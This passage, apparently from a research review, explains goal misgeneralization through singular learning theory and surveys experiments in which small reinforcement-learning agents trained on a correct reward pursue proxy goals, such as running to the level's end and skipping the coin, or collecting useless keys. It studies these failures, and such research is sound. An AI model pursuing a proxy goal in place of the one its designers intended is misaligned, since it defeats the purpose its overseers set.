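where k is n/log n for n training examples, and log is the natural logarithm. If k is 1,000 and the loss is 0.1 higher on average along the walk, the estimate is 100.

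The definition applies at a local minimum, and a network may not be at one during training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume itself instead of the rate at which it shrinks. This works far from a minimum, but the theory of how a learner trades accuracy against complexity uses the exponent λ.

### The free energy formula

That theory describes a Bayesian learner, which, unlike gradient descent, assigns a probability to every set of parameters w and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It starts from a prior distribution φ(w). After n examples with average loss L(w), the probability of each w is proportional to φ(w)e^(−nL(w)). Parameters with a lower loss gain probability, and their advantage grows with n.

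To find how much probability a region around w* has, one adds up e^(−nL(w)) over the region. Parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum contribute roughly e^(−nL(w*)) each, and those with a higher loss contribute much less. The total is therefore about e^(−nL(w*)) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ). The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the total:

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

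A region with lower free energy has more probability. The argument here ignores constants and the prior, but Watanabe proved the formula rigorously.

His proof covers learners that predict labels or other data. Elliott and colleagues extend it to reinforcement learning, where they face two obstacles. The first is that rewards are not probabilities. They borrow a principle from control theory to treat regret as minus the logarithm of a probability, so an episode with regret g gets a weight of e^(−g).

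The other obstacle is that the learner has to assess every policy, but each episode comes from whichever policy was controlling the mouse. Elliott and colleagues therefore multiply each episode's regret by a ratio, the episode's probability under the policy being assessed divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Suppose an episode consists of two moves up, the old policy made each move with probability 0.5, and the policy being assessed always moves up. The policy being assessed would produce this episode four times as often, so the episode's regret counts four times. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

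With these changes the formula becomes

F = nG + λ log n

plus an error that grows more slowly than log n. Here n is the number of episodes and G is the policy's regret (not the return Gₜ in the REINFORCE update). The term for regret grows in proportion to n, while the term for complexity grows only with its logarithm. With few episodes complexity can decide between two policies, but with enough episodes regret always does.

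### When the better policy takes over

Compare a simple policy that has regret G₁ and coefficient λ₁ with a better but more complex one that has regret G₂ and coefficient λ₂. Write δG for G₁ − G₂ and δλ for λ₂ − λ₁, both positive. Then

F₁ − F₂ = nδG − δλ log n

The simple policy is more probable as long as this difference is negative. The better policy takes over at the number of episodes n* where the difference is zero, which means

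n*/log n* = δλ/δG

Suppose δλ is 100, which is about the difference that Elliott and colleagues estimated between the first two stages of the mouse's training. If the regret gap δG is 0.05, the right-hand side is 2,000. The solution is about 19,800 episodes, since the logarithm of 19,800 is about 9.9. Smaller gaps give much larger numbers:

| Regret gap δG | δλ/δG | Episodes before the better policy takes over (n*) |
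|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | about 9,100 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | about 19,800 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 116,700 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | about 1,416,000 |

The simpler policy stays ahead for longer when the difference in loss is smaller. Reducing the difference fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.01, multiplies n* by almost six.

The change is also abrupt. With a gap of 0.05 and 10,000 episodes, the simple policy's free energy is lower by about 421, which makes its region e⁴²¹ times as probable. Close to n*, every 100 further episodes multiply the odds in favour of the better policy by about 90, so nearly all the probability moves from one region to the other within a few hundred episodes. Elliott and colleagues call this a Bayesian phase transition.

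In the 99-in-100 grid, where the gap is at most about 0.009, the cheese-going policy would become favored after roughly 130,000 episodes if δλ were 100. Moving the cheese in ten episodes out of 100 would raise the gap to about 0.09 and lower n* to roughly 10,000. If the cheese never leaves the corner, the gap is zero and the formula gives no n*. The policy with the smaller coefficient is then favored by a factor of about n^δλ, and more data of the same kind only increases that factor.

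Rearranging the formula connects it to the theorem about small losses. The simple policy stays ahead while

δG < δλ · (log n)/n

The right-hand side acts as a tolerance, like ε in the theorem. When δλ is 100, it is about 0.0115 after 100,000 episodes and about 0.0014 after a million. In the theorem, the tolerance is an assumption, and the result doesn't determine which policy within it training will produce. For a Bayesian learner, the formula shows how the tolerance shrinks with more data and which policy is most probable.

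With a gap of 0.01, a wrong policy would still be favored after a million episodes only if it were much simpler than the intended one, with a coefficient lower by more than 724. A wrong policy that was only a little simpler would have stopped being favored long before then.

### Simplest so far instead of first found

The most contestable part of the claim about training is that training tends to pick the solution it reaches first. The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, which doesn't search and so doesn't reach any solution first. Its probabilities depend on the prior and the data, not on a starting point or a route through parameter space. A policy that goes to the corner is probable early on because it best trades off regret against complexity for the data seen so far. It stops being probable once there are enough data to justify a more complex policy.

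If a wrong objective persists because training reached it first, then one the network has already learned should survive further training on similar data. If the Bayesian explanation is right instead, a simple wrong objective should be replaced after enough episodes, and sooner when its regret is higher.

Elliott and colleagues argue that a network may fall short of the optimal policy because a simpler policy is the best choice given the amount of data. An ideal Bayesian learner would also choose the simpler policy. The usual view of training is instead that later policies refine and add to earlier ones, and that a network falls short because the optimizer was flawed or compute ran out.

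Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that a simpler, misaligned solution can be more probable than the intended one while the number of training examples, n, is small, even if the intended solution has the lowest loss on the training data. Designers therefore need data on which the intended objective scores best, and they need either enough of those data or data on which the wrong objective scores much worse.

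The formula does not imply that the wrong policy is simpler. If the intended policy had both lower regret and a lower coefficient, the formula would always rank it higher. Whether wrong objectives tend to have lower coefficients depends on the particular task and network, and cannot be determined from the formula alone. The formula does add to the informal debate a quantity that experimenters can estimate.

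### Where the theory may not apply

The main condition in Elliott and colleagues' proof is that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting situation. This holds in the grid, where the mouse's moves fully determine what happens, but it can fail in environments that involve chance. If the best option is a gamble that gives a return of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the best expected return is 0.6, and a winning episode exceeds it by 0.4. Elliott and colleagues think that extending the proof much beyond this condition will require new techniques.

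A policy that goes to the corner is not a global minimum of the regret if the cheese sometimes lies elsewhere, so it can be at most a local minimum. Applying the formula there also requires the noise in estimates of how regret changes around the policy to shrink along with the change itself. The main condition guarantees this at global minima, but at other local minima it must be checked case by case. A version of the formula that uses the exact regret instead of an estimate from episodes avoids this requirement.

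Elliott and colleagues also assume that the network can represent an optimal policy, which may be false if the network is too small for its task. They further assume that the policy depends on the parameters through analytic functions, which have no kinks. This excludes rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The network in their experiments uses these very common units, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

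The equation for n* is also approximate, because it drops the error term and the influence of the prior. If the prior favored the simple region by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, n* in the example with a gap of 0.05 would rise from about 19,800 to about 22,000. A different prior can also remove the change. Elliott and colleagues regard it as an empirical question whether ignoring the error term is reasonable.

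The largest gap is between the Bayesian learner and gradient descent. Gradient descent moves by small local steps, so it cannot compare the volumes of regions it has never visited, and it may get stuck. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters it finds are not necessarily the most probable ones. Their working hypothesis is that gradient descent at a given step favors parameters similar to those a Bayesian learner would favor for some n, and that this n grows during training. Elliott and colleagues describe the exact relationship as an open problem.

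The number n in the formula cannot simply be the number of training episodes. Elliott and colleagues use 9,600 episodes for each step of gradient descent, so 19,800 episodes is about two steps. In the run they describe in most detail, the cheese lay on a random cell in about 60 percent of episodes, which makes the regret gap much larger than 0.05 and should make the change happen sooner. But the network was still heading for the corner after 2,000 steps.

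A similar problem is that n* depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles δG, which cuts n* from about 19,800 to about 9,100, but it leaves the best policies unchanged. It would also barely affect training in these experiments, because they use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients.

Elliott and colleagues therefore make only qualitative predictions about gradient descent. They expect regret to alternate between plateaus and sudden drops, and the local learning coefficient to rise at each drop.

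## Experiments in which small agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward

The theorem about small losses shows that policies pursuing a proxy goal can score well in training, but not that training produces such policies. To find out whether it does, researchers have trained small agents on a correct reward and then tested them where the intended goal and a proxy goal require different behaviour.

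### Two proposals from 2019

In 2019 Evan Hubinger proposed training an agent to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end, and then testing it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. He wanted to see whether the agent would get lost or navigate well to the wrong place. He guessed that agents would learn proxies that were easier to pursue than the real goal, or simpler to specify in terms of the network's input.

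He also thought the test would work only if the network ran an internal search. Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal, disagreed because he thought a network could apply its skills in new situations using heuristics that don't look like search.

Matthew Barnett proposed a maze containing keys and chests. Any key opens any chest, and both then disappear. The agent gets a reward only for opening chests. In training there are few keys and many chests, so an agent that just collects keys will keep coming across chests to open. In the test there are many keys and few chests. Barnett compared this to the human appetite for calories, which were once scarce and are now abundant. To check the result, he suggested writing one program by hand that collects keys and another that opens chests, and seeing which the trained agent resembled more.

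### A coin that always lay at the end

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested both ideas in experiments in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An expanded version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), adds tests and uses the name that is now standard.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Their networks had no memory and chose each move from the current screen alone, so they could not have planned a deception.

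Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they usually ran to the end of the level without collecting the coin. The coin still had some effect on their behavior, however. To account for accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents would miss an invisible coin. Even agents that had never encountered a moved coin in training missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one.

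They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11 percent of training levels. Placing it randomly in 2 percent of levels greatly improved the results, and larger shares helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that 2 percent prevented the failure, which is a little stronger than the original wording.

"Reach the end of the level" only approximately describes what the agents had learned. They were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an actor to choose the moves and a critic to estimate the return to expect from each situation. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent carried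 on through it all 114 times it got there. So "move right" predicts the actor's behaviour and "reach the wall" fits the critic's estimates, but neither is the goal that earned the reward.

The same team trained agents in mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When the team moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. In another version, the reward was a yellow line, and the test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to it. Preferring the gem is a wrong goal only if the designer cared about shape, and nothing in training indicated that.

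Barnett's keys-and-chests experiment also turned out roughly as he had predicted. With twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate internal search, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it, as Shah had expected.

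### Felled trees and a bad guide

In the other experiments, the researchers changed something between training and testing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world where the agent causes the change itself. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent keeps learning in a world that never resets, so there is no separate test.

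At first the agent moved at random, rarely chopped anything and usually had about ten trees around it. Any improvement at chopping earned more reward, so its experience fitted the goals "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" equally well. Once the agent became competent, it felled every tree in most copies of the world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It then learned to leave the last few trees alone, and eventually it chopped freely only when at least seven were standing. In a variant where trees could not grow back from nothing, it wiped them out permanently.

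The recovery is a counterexample to the claim that training keeps the first solution it reaches. The first competent policy was wrong, and further training replaced it because the reward collapsed. In the variant, the same mistake kept the agent from getting the experience that would have corrected it. A 2024 project, *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization*, set out to rebuild this world from its published description so that researchers could run an agent in it as a replication.

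In a second example, an agent in a simulated 3D landscape had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, even though its input included its past reward. It kept losing reward and usually scored worse than it would have by doing nothing.

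### How rare the distinguishing situations can be

CoinRun agents improved greatly when the coin was moved in 2 percent of training levels, but Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share except zero. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested smaller shares in new versions of three of the earlier mazes. Each maze is a 13 by 13 grid with randomly placed walls. A share α of the training levels came from a generator of situations in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and the rest came from a generator in which they call for much the same behaviour. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and also tried 0 and 1.

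For ordinary training, they used domain randomization, which draws fresh levels from a fixed mixture and adjusts the policy to raise its average return. They then measured each trained policy's return on 256 distinguishing levels.

| World | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training stopped going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
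| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

These shares are large, because training covers so many levels. Each update used 256 levels for 128 steps apiece, so a run of 200 million steps in the corner world covered roughly 1.5 million levels. With α at 1 percent, about 15,000 of those had the cheese in a random position, and ordinary training still produced a mouse that tended to go to the corner. The same paper reports that adversarial training, which selects levels where the policy has high regret, usually needs far fewer such levels to prevent this.

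The change from "go to the corner" to "go to the cheese" was also gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained mouse from each setting in the corner world and tested it on 122 levels that differed only in where the cheese was. Mice trained with a larger α generally found the cheese in more of these positions, though some had blind spots.

The result for the dish depended heavily on how the experimenters presented the dish to the network. The input was a stack of grids of zeros and ones. One grid marked the cheese, while six identical grids marked the dish to encourage the network to rely on it. With only one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even when α was small. The extra copies contained no new information, so a rational learner would have no reason to treat them as evidence about the goal. But they made the proxy easier for the network to learn, which fits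 Hubinger's guess about which proxies agents would learn.

Longer training helped to a limited extent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this only in the dish world, where they extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. With α at 0.1 percent, the mouse gradually stopped going for the dish, so at that share more training on the same mixture could remove the wrong goal. They read this as consistent with their theorem, since longer training should bring the policy closer to the best return.

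At smaller shares the extra training did much less, and the wrong goal persisted. The networks trained with α at 0.01 percent may have needed more levels from the distinguishing generator, rather than being stuck. Their 1.5 billion steps included only about 1,200 such levels. The runs with α at 0.1 percent had already included about 1,600 after 200 million steps, when the networks still pursued the wrong goal.

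The sweep also replicates the earlier finding. It used new mazes, new code and a new way of giving the network its input, and when training included no distinguishing levels, the agents again pursued the proxy goals. Elliott and colleagues similarly found networks that went to the corner in their open grid. Because both teams built on the earlier designs, these results are evidence that the effect persists across changes in implementation, not that it is common across tasks.

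### Telling a wrong goal from a missing skill

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the same policies on the distinguishing levels by the proxy goal, which was never used in training, to check whether the mice were just lost. A mouse got a point for first reaching the corner in one world and for reaching the dish in another. The proxy return was high where the true return was low. The policies also did well on levels where the goals agree, except those trained only on levels with many keys and few chests.

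The check is less direct for keys and chests, because overvaluing keys is hard to express as a reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead counted the keys the mouse carried. The test levels contain at most three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has probably collected too many.

Langosco and colleagues counted CoinRun agents that died or got stuck as failing at the task, and agents that missed a moved coin but reached the end of the level as pursuing the wrong goal. Reaching the end takes most of the skills that reaching the coin does, so the second outcome is hard to explain by a lack of skill.

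"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also formally defines goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. One is a mixture of agents, each of which pursues some goal, and the other is a mixture of devices, which follow fixed rules without a goal. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if its reward is low and its path is, on average, more probable under the mixture of agents.

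Langosco and colleagues applied this definition to hand-scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. Paths that went straight to the goal's former location had a probability of about e⁻¹⁴ under the mixture of agents and e⁻³⁰ under the mixture of devices, so they almost certainly came from an agent if the two start out equally likely. Paths that wandered at random had only about a 7 percent chance of coming from an agent, unless they crossed a memorized route. The method separates the two failures in this small example, but the researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

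Shah and colleagues are stricter, counting a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is also capable of the *intended* task in the new situation, by which they mean that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. The spheres agent shows how this differs from a loss of capability. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, whereas with the bad guide it moved skilfully past obstacles to the wrong spheres.

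A high proxy return is not enough to meet this stricter condition. A mouse that can reach the top-left corner of any maze has shown that it can navigate, but it may never have learned a route to anywhere else. Its proxy return also doesn't show whether a little tuning would teach it to find the cheese. The tree-chopping agent is another doubtful case. It took a long time to learn to chop sustainably, which could mean that it had the wrong goal or that it had not yet learned how trees grow back.

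### Whether the designers built the failure in

An obvious objection is that these results are unsurprising, since no learner could tell which goal the designer meant if the coin was always at the end of the level. Hubinger anticipated this objection in 2019. He thought this simple observation captured a good part of the problem, but he wanted a demonstration in an environment where nobody had deliberately made the two goals indistinguishable.

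Koch and colleagues reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, and that more realistic environments are likely to contain proxies that track the reward in training but not later. Their reply is reasonable, but in it they concede that the CoinRun agent made no mistake that its training could have corrected. The reply also depends on their prediction about realistic environments, which the experiment does not test.

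The runs with rare distinguishing levels are better evidence against the objection, because in those runs the reward favours going to the cheese, and with α at 1 percent the training program had thousands of levels to learn this from. The theorem allowed for policies that go to the corner anyway, and the sweep shows that ordinary gradient-based training can produce one.

Langosco and colleagues saw something similar when they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. To their surprise, the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner was only a rough guide to where the cheese was.

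Shah and colleagues found the same problem in another grid world, this time without a rare type of level. An agent earns reward by collecting apples while monsters chase it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but destroy a monster on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept gathering shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. Training had rewarded apples and never shields, so it contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

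The objection is still partly right, because the experimenters chose tasks with an easy proxy, and in the dish world they made the proxy even easier. Thresholds of 1 or 10 percent therefore describe these mazes and networks, and are little evidence of how often such a good proxy occurs in tasks that nobody designed to contain one. The closest example of such a task is the one in which the agent followed the bad guide. That agent came from another team's work on agents that learn by watching others, and Shah and colleagues describe its failure as found "in the wild".

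## Experiments on what decides between solutions with similar loss

Agents in the mazes often kept pursuing a proxy goal even when training included some situations that distinguished it from the intended goal. Training may have settled on the proxy because it reached the proxy first and little then pushed the network to change, or because more of the network's parameter settings produce the proxy than the intended goal. To separate these explanations, researchers have recorded networks throughout training, changed what the networks learned earlier, varied only the random choices in training, and compared gradient descent with random sampling.

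### Watching one mouse learn

The runs that Elliott and colleagues recorded in the open grid show the order in which the mouse learns its policies. They trained the network with REINFORCE and examined copies of it from different points in training. The grid has only 14,520 situations, so they could calculate each copy's regret exactly.

They sorted the copies into stages automatically. For each copy, they measured how far its move probabilities, across all situations, were from the nearest policy that fits a given stage. They counted the copy as in that stage if this distance was less than 15 percent of the maximum possible. Small changes to this threshold hardly moved the boundaries between stages.

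They also estimated the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex a solution is, in 25 runs that differed only in their random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial parameters and the order of the examples.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean estimated coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
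| Middle | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Final | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Each stage lasted a long time and gave way to the next quickly, with a sharp fall in regret and a sharp rise in the estimated coefficient. Elliott and colleagues expected this pattern from the free energy formula. However, they chose the setting for these 25 runs (cheese on a random cell in 60 percent of episodes and a discount factor of 0.98) because it produced the largest share of runs with all three stages.

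In that setting, the middle policy's loss was far from small. On its way to the corner, the mouse can pass through the cheese only if the cheese is no lower and no further right than the mouse. This condition fails in 10,285 of the 14,520 situations, so the mouse misses the cheese in about 71 percent of the episodes where its position is random. With enough time to finish every episode, the best possible average return is about 0.86, and the middle policy falls about 0.37 short of it. Training could therefore still improve the return a lot by moving past this policy, and it did. The experiment shows the order in which training found these policies, but it isn't an example of training stopping for good at the first policy with a small loss.

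The order also varied somewhat. Elliott and colleagues tried twelve settings, with the cheese on a random cell in 40 to 70 percent of episodes and discount factors of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and used 14 or 15 seeds for each. The first stage was always moving up or left at random, which the mouse reached after very few steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and random cheese in 60 or 70 percent of episodes, it then went directly to the final stage. With a discount factor of 0.98 and random cheese in 70 percent of episodes, only some seeds skipped the middle stage.

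Hubinger and colleagues had argued that a network should learn a proxy first because pursuing the intended goal requires everything that pursuing the proxy requires, and more. The first stage fits this argument, since it requires no information about the grid. The skipped stage fits it less well, because a network can apparently learn to reach the cheese without first learning to take a shortest path to the corner, unless it passed through that stage too briefly to be detected.

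In the runs that did enter the middle stage, a simple formula predicted how many steps of gradient descent this took:

steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

Here α is the share of episodes with the cheese on a random cell and γ is the discount factor. The formula gives about 990 steps for the setting with the 25 runs, and its worst error over all the runs was about 9 percent. According to the formula, raising α by 0.1 delays the middle stage by about 70 steps, although Elliott and colleagues had reasoned that a larger α would give the mouse more incentive to leave the first stage.

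The networks also kept changing after they had learned to go straight to the cheese. In every run, the estimated coefficient gradually fell during the final stage, although the policy and its regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. This is evidence that the parameters can keep moving after the loss becomes small.

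### Changing what the agent learned earlier

If learning a goal first helps it persist, agents with different early training should behave differently even after the same final training. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that look for coloured shapes in small mazes.

Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid with random walls, which the agent sees as an image. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it. The goal is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training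 and 96 with two.

To find out what the agents had learned to pursue, researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs. The pairs included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals.

Nothing in this training required the agents to have consistent preferences, since every training maze contained a single object. To check whether they did, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. It gives each object a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

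1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

For each agent, they fitted 24 scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 percent of cases on average. This average covers 298 agents, including 190 additional ones trained under other conditions, mostly with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. An agent would have been much harder to predict if it had no stable preferences, or if it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

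An agent's preferences depended on its whole training history. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and had also gained a preference for crosses. On average, agents trained in two stages kept their earlier preferences, whether or not their two goals shared a feature.

When the goals shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent that already valued red and then trained on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

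The likely reason is that an agent that already heads for red objects will reach a red cross. In some of these runs, performance did not drop when the goal changed, so responding to the cross's shape would have added little reward. Hebbar and Hubinger had described this possibility as an early feature "screening off" a later one. Similarly, the old preference for blue survived because the second stage contained no blue objects, so the preference could not lower the agent's reward.

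### Predicting an agent's preferences from its history

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from a description of its training. They call the method latent policy gradients, because it applies gradient ascent to a few hidden, or latent, numbers that stand in for the network's 4.8 million parameters. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest.
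2. Represent the agent by ten numbers w. The value it places on an object is v = φ · Sw, where S is a table that makes some features count for more than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another.
3. When an object is alone in the maze, set the probability that the agent reaches it to p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).
4. Simulate a stage of training by adjusting w in small steps to increase p + τh(p). The function h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so a larger τ describes agents that pursue their goal less reliably.
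5. Start the next stage from the w that the previous stage produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to bring them closer.

Only the last step uses the real agents' choices. It fits 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents. In mazes with one object, each simulated stage pushes the goal's value towards 1/τ and then stops. The fitted τ is about 0.70, which gives a value of 1.43 and a probability of about 81 percent of reaching the goal.

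A simplified version of the model shows how it produces the effects of history. Suppose all features count equally and start with a value of zero, and a stage ends when the goal's value reaches 1. Training on a red ring then gives red and ring a value of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red cross, its value is already 0.5 because it is red. Training only has to add another 0.5, which it splits between red and cross.

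| Training | Value of red | Value of ring | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The old feature persists, the shared one grows stronger, and the new one ends up weaker than it would have been without the first stage. In this simplified version, an agent trained on a red ring and then a red cross would value the ring (1.25) above the cross (1), its more recent goal. With a blue ring and a red cross, all four features would end at 0.5 in either order, which fits Brown and Young's finding that order matters only when the goals overlap.

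In the fitted model, however, features do not count equally. Shapes usually matter more than colours, and the cross matters most. Black matters least, perhaps because the walls are also black. So what an agent learns from a given history also depends on which features its network picks up easily.

Brown and Young scored the model's predictions of choices. The score is zero for perfect predictions and grows as the predicted probabilities get further from the observed ones. They compared the model with versions that used less information about training.

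| Method | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model therefore generalized from agents that had only one stage to predict the effect of a second. It also predicted new training histories almost as well as those it was fitted to, with an error of 0.153 on agents left out of the fit.

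The model was less accurate than the Elo scores, which were right 89.7 percent of the time. With near-ties left out, the model picked the more popular object in 87.7 percent of pairs when it also had to predict how often the agent would reach neither object. When Brown and Young ignored those failures and compared only the two objects, it was right in 79.0 percent. The Elo scores had an advantage because they used each agent's own choices, while the model had only the agent's training history.

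Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, so what an agent learned earlier clearly matters. The predictions hardly change when the model leaves out only the order of the stages, and on the full set of agents this version achieves 99 percent of the full model's improvement over equal probabilities. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation, and suggest that their model may not fully capture its effect.

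They trained each agent with only one seed, so differences between individual agents may partly reflect chance, although averages over many agents are more reliable. They also suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of earlier goals. The experiment changes the order of tasks, which differs somewhat from the order in which training finds solutions to a single task.

### Changing only the random seed

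If runs that differ only in their seed can end in different solutions, then the data and the network's architecture don't determine the outcome. The best-known demonstration that they can is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). The paper trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial parameters of a small final component that produces the answer.

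On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two gave the same answer to about 93 percent of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs where understanding the grammar leads to a different answer than a shortcut, which is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear there. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model using the shortcut would answer that it does. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent and averaged 19 percent, where guessing would get 50.

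These models label sentences and do not pursue goals, but the shortcut resembles a proxy goal, and the special sentences resemble situations that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, that training doesn't favor any of them, and that small random differences therefore determine which one it reaches.

There is some evidence that the two kinds of solution occupy separate low-loss regions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a result by Juneja and colleagues, who checked which of the 100 networks are connected by low-loss paths through parameter space. Grouping the networks by these connections gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by whether they relied on the shortcut. All 100 started from the same trained BERT, so small differences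 in training were enough to put them in different regions.

However, one failure did not depend on the seed. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, yet none of the 100 networks got more than 4 percent of such examples right. The cause must be something the runs shared, such as the data, the architecture or the original BERT. McCoy and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on six kinds of network, in which two different rules fitted the training data. Some kinds of network learned the same rule in every run, while others learned different rules depending on the seed.

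D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same effect in systems closer to practical use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on data like the training data. They distinguish this from failures in which a misleading feature improves the training score. In those cases, repeated runs should all make the same mistake, whereas runs of an underspecified procedure can make different ones.

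The paper's clearest example uses 50 photograph classifiers that differ only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones. Thirty copies of a larger network, first trained on 300 million images, showed similar variation, so more data and a larger network did not remove the problem.

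D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten networks differed only in the random initial parameters for the last phase of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The researchers also repeated the BERT result and found that the seed used in BERT's original training mattered too.

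This variation is much smaller than the 0 to 66 percent range in the language experiment. Pixelation mainly makes photographs harder to recognise, and the test was not designed to separate a particular shortcut from the intended rule. Most of the drop from 76 to 20 percent was common to all 50 networks, so it is closer to a capability failure than to an arbitrary choice between two rules.

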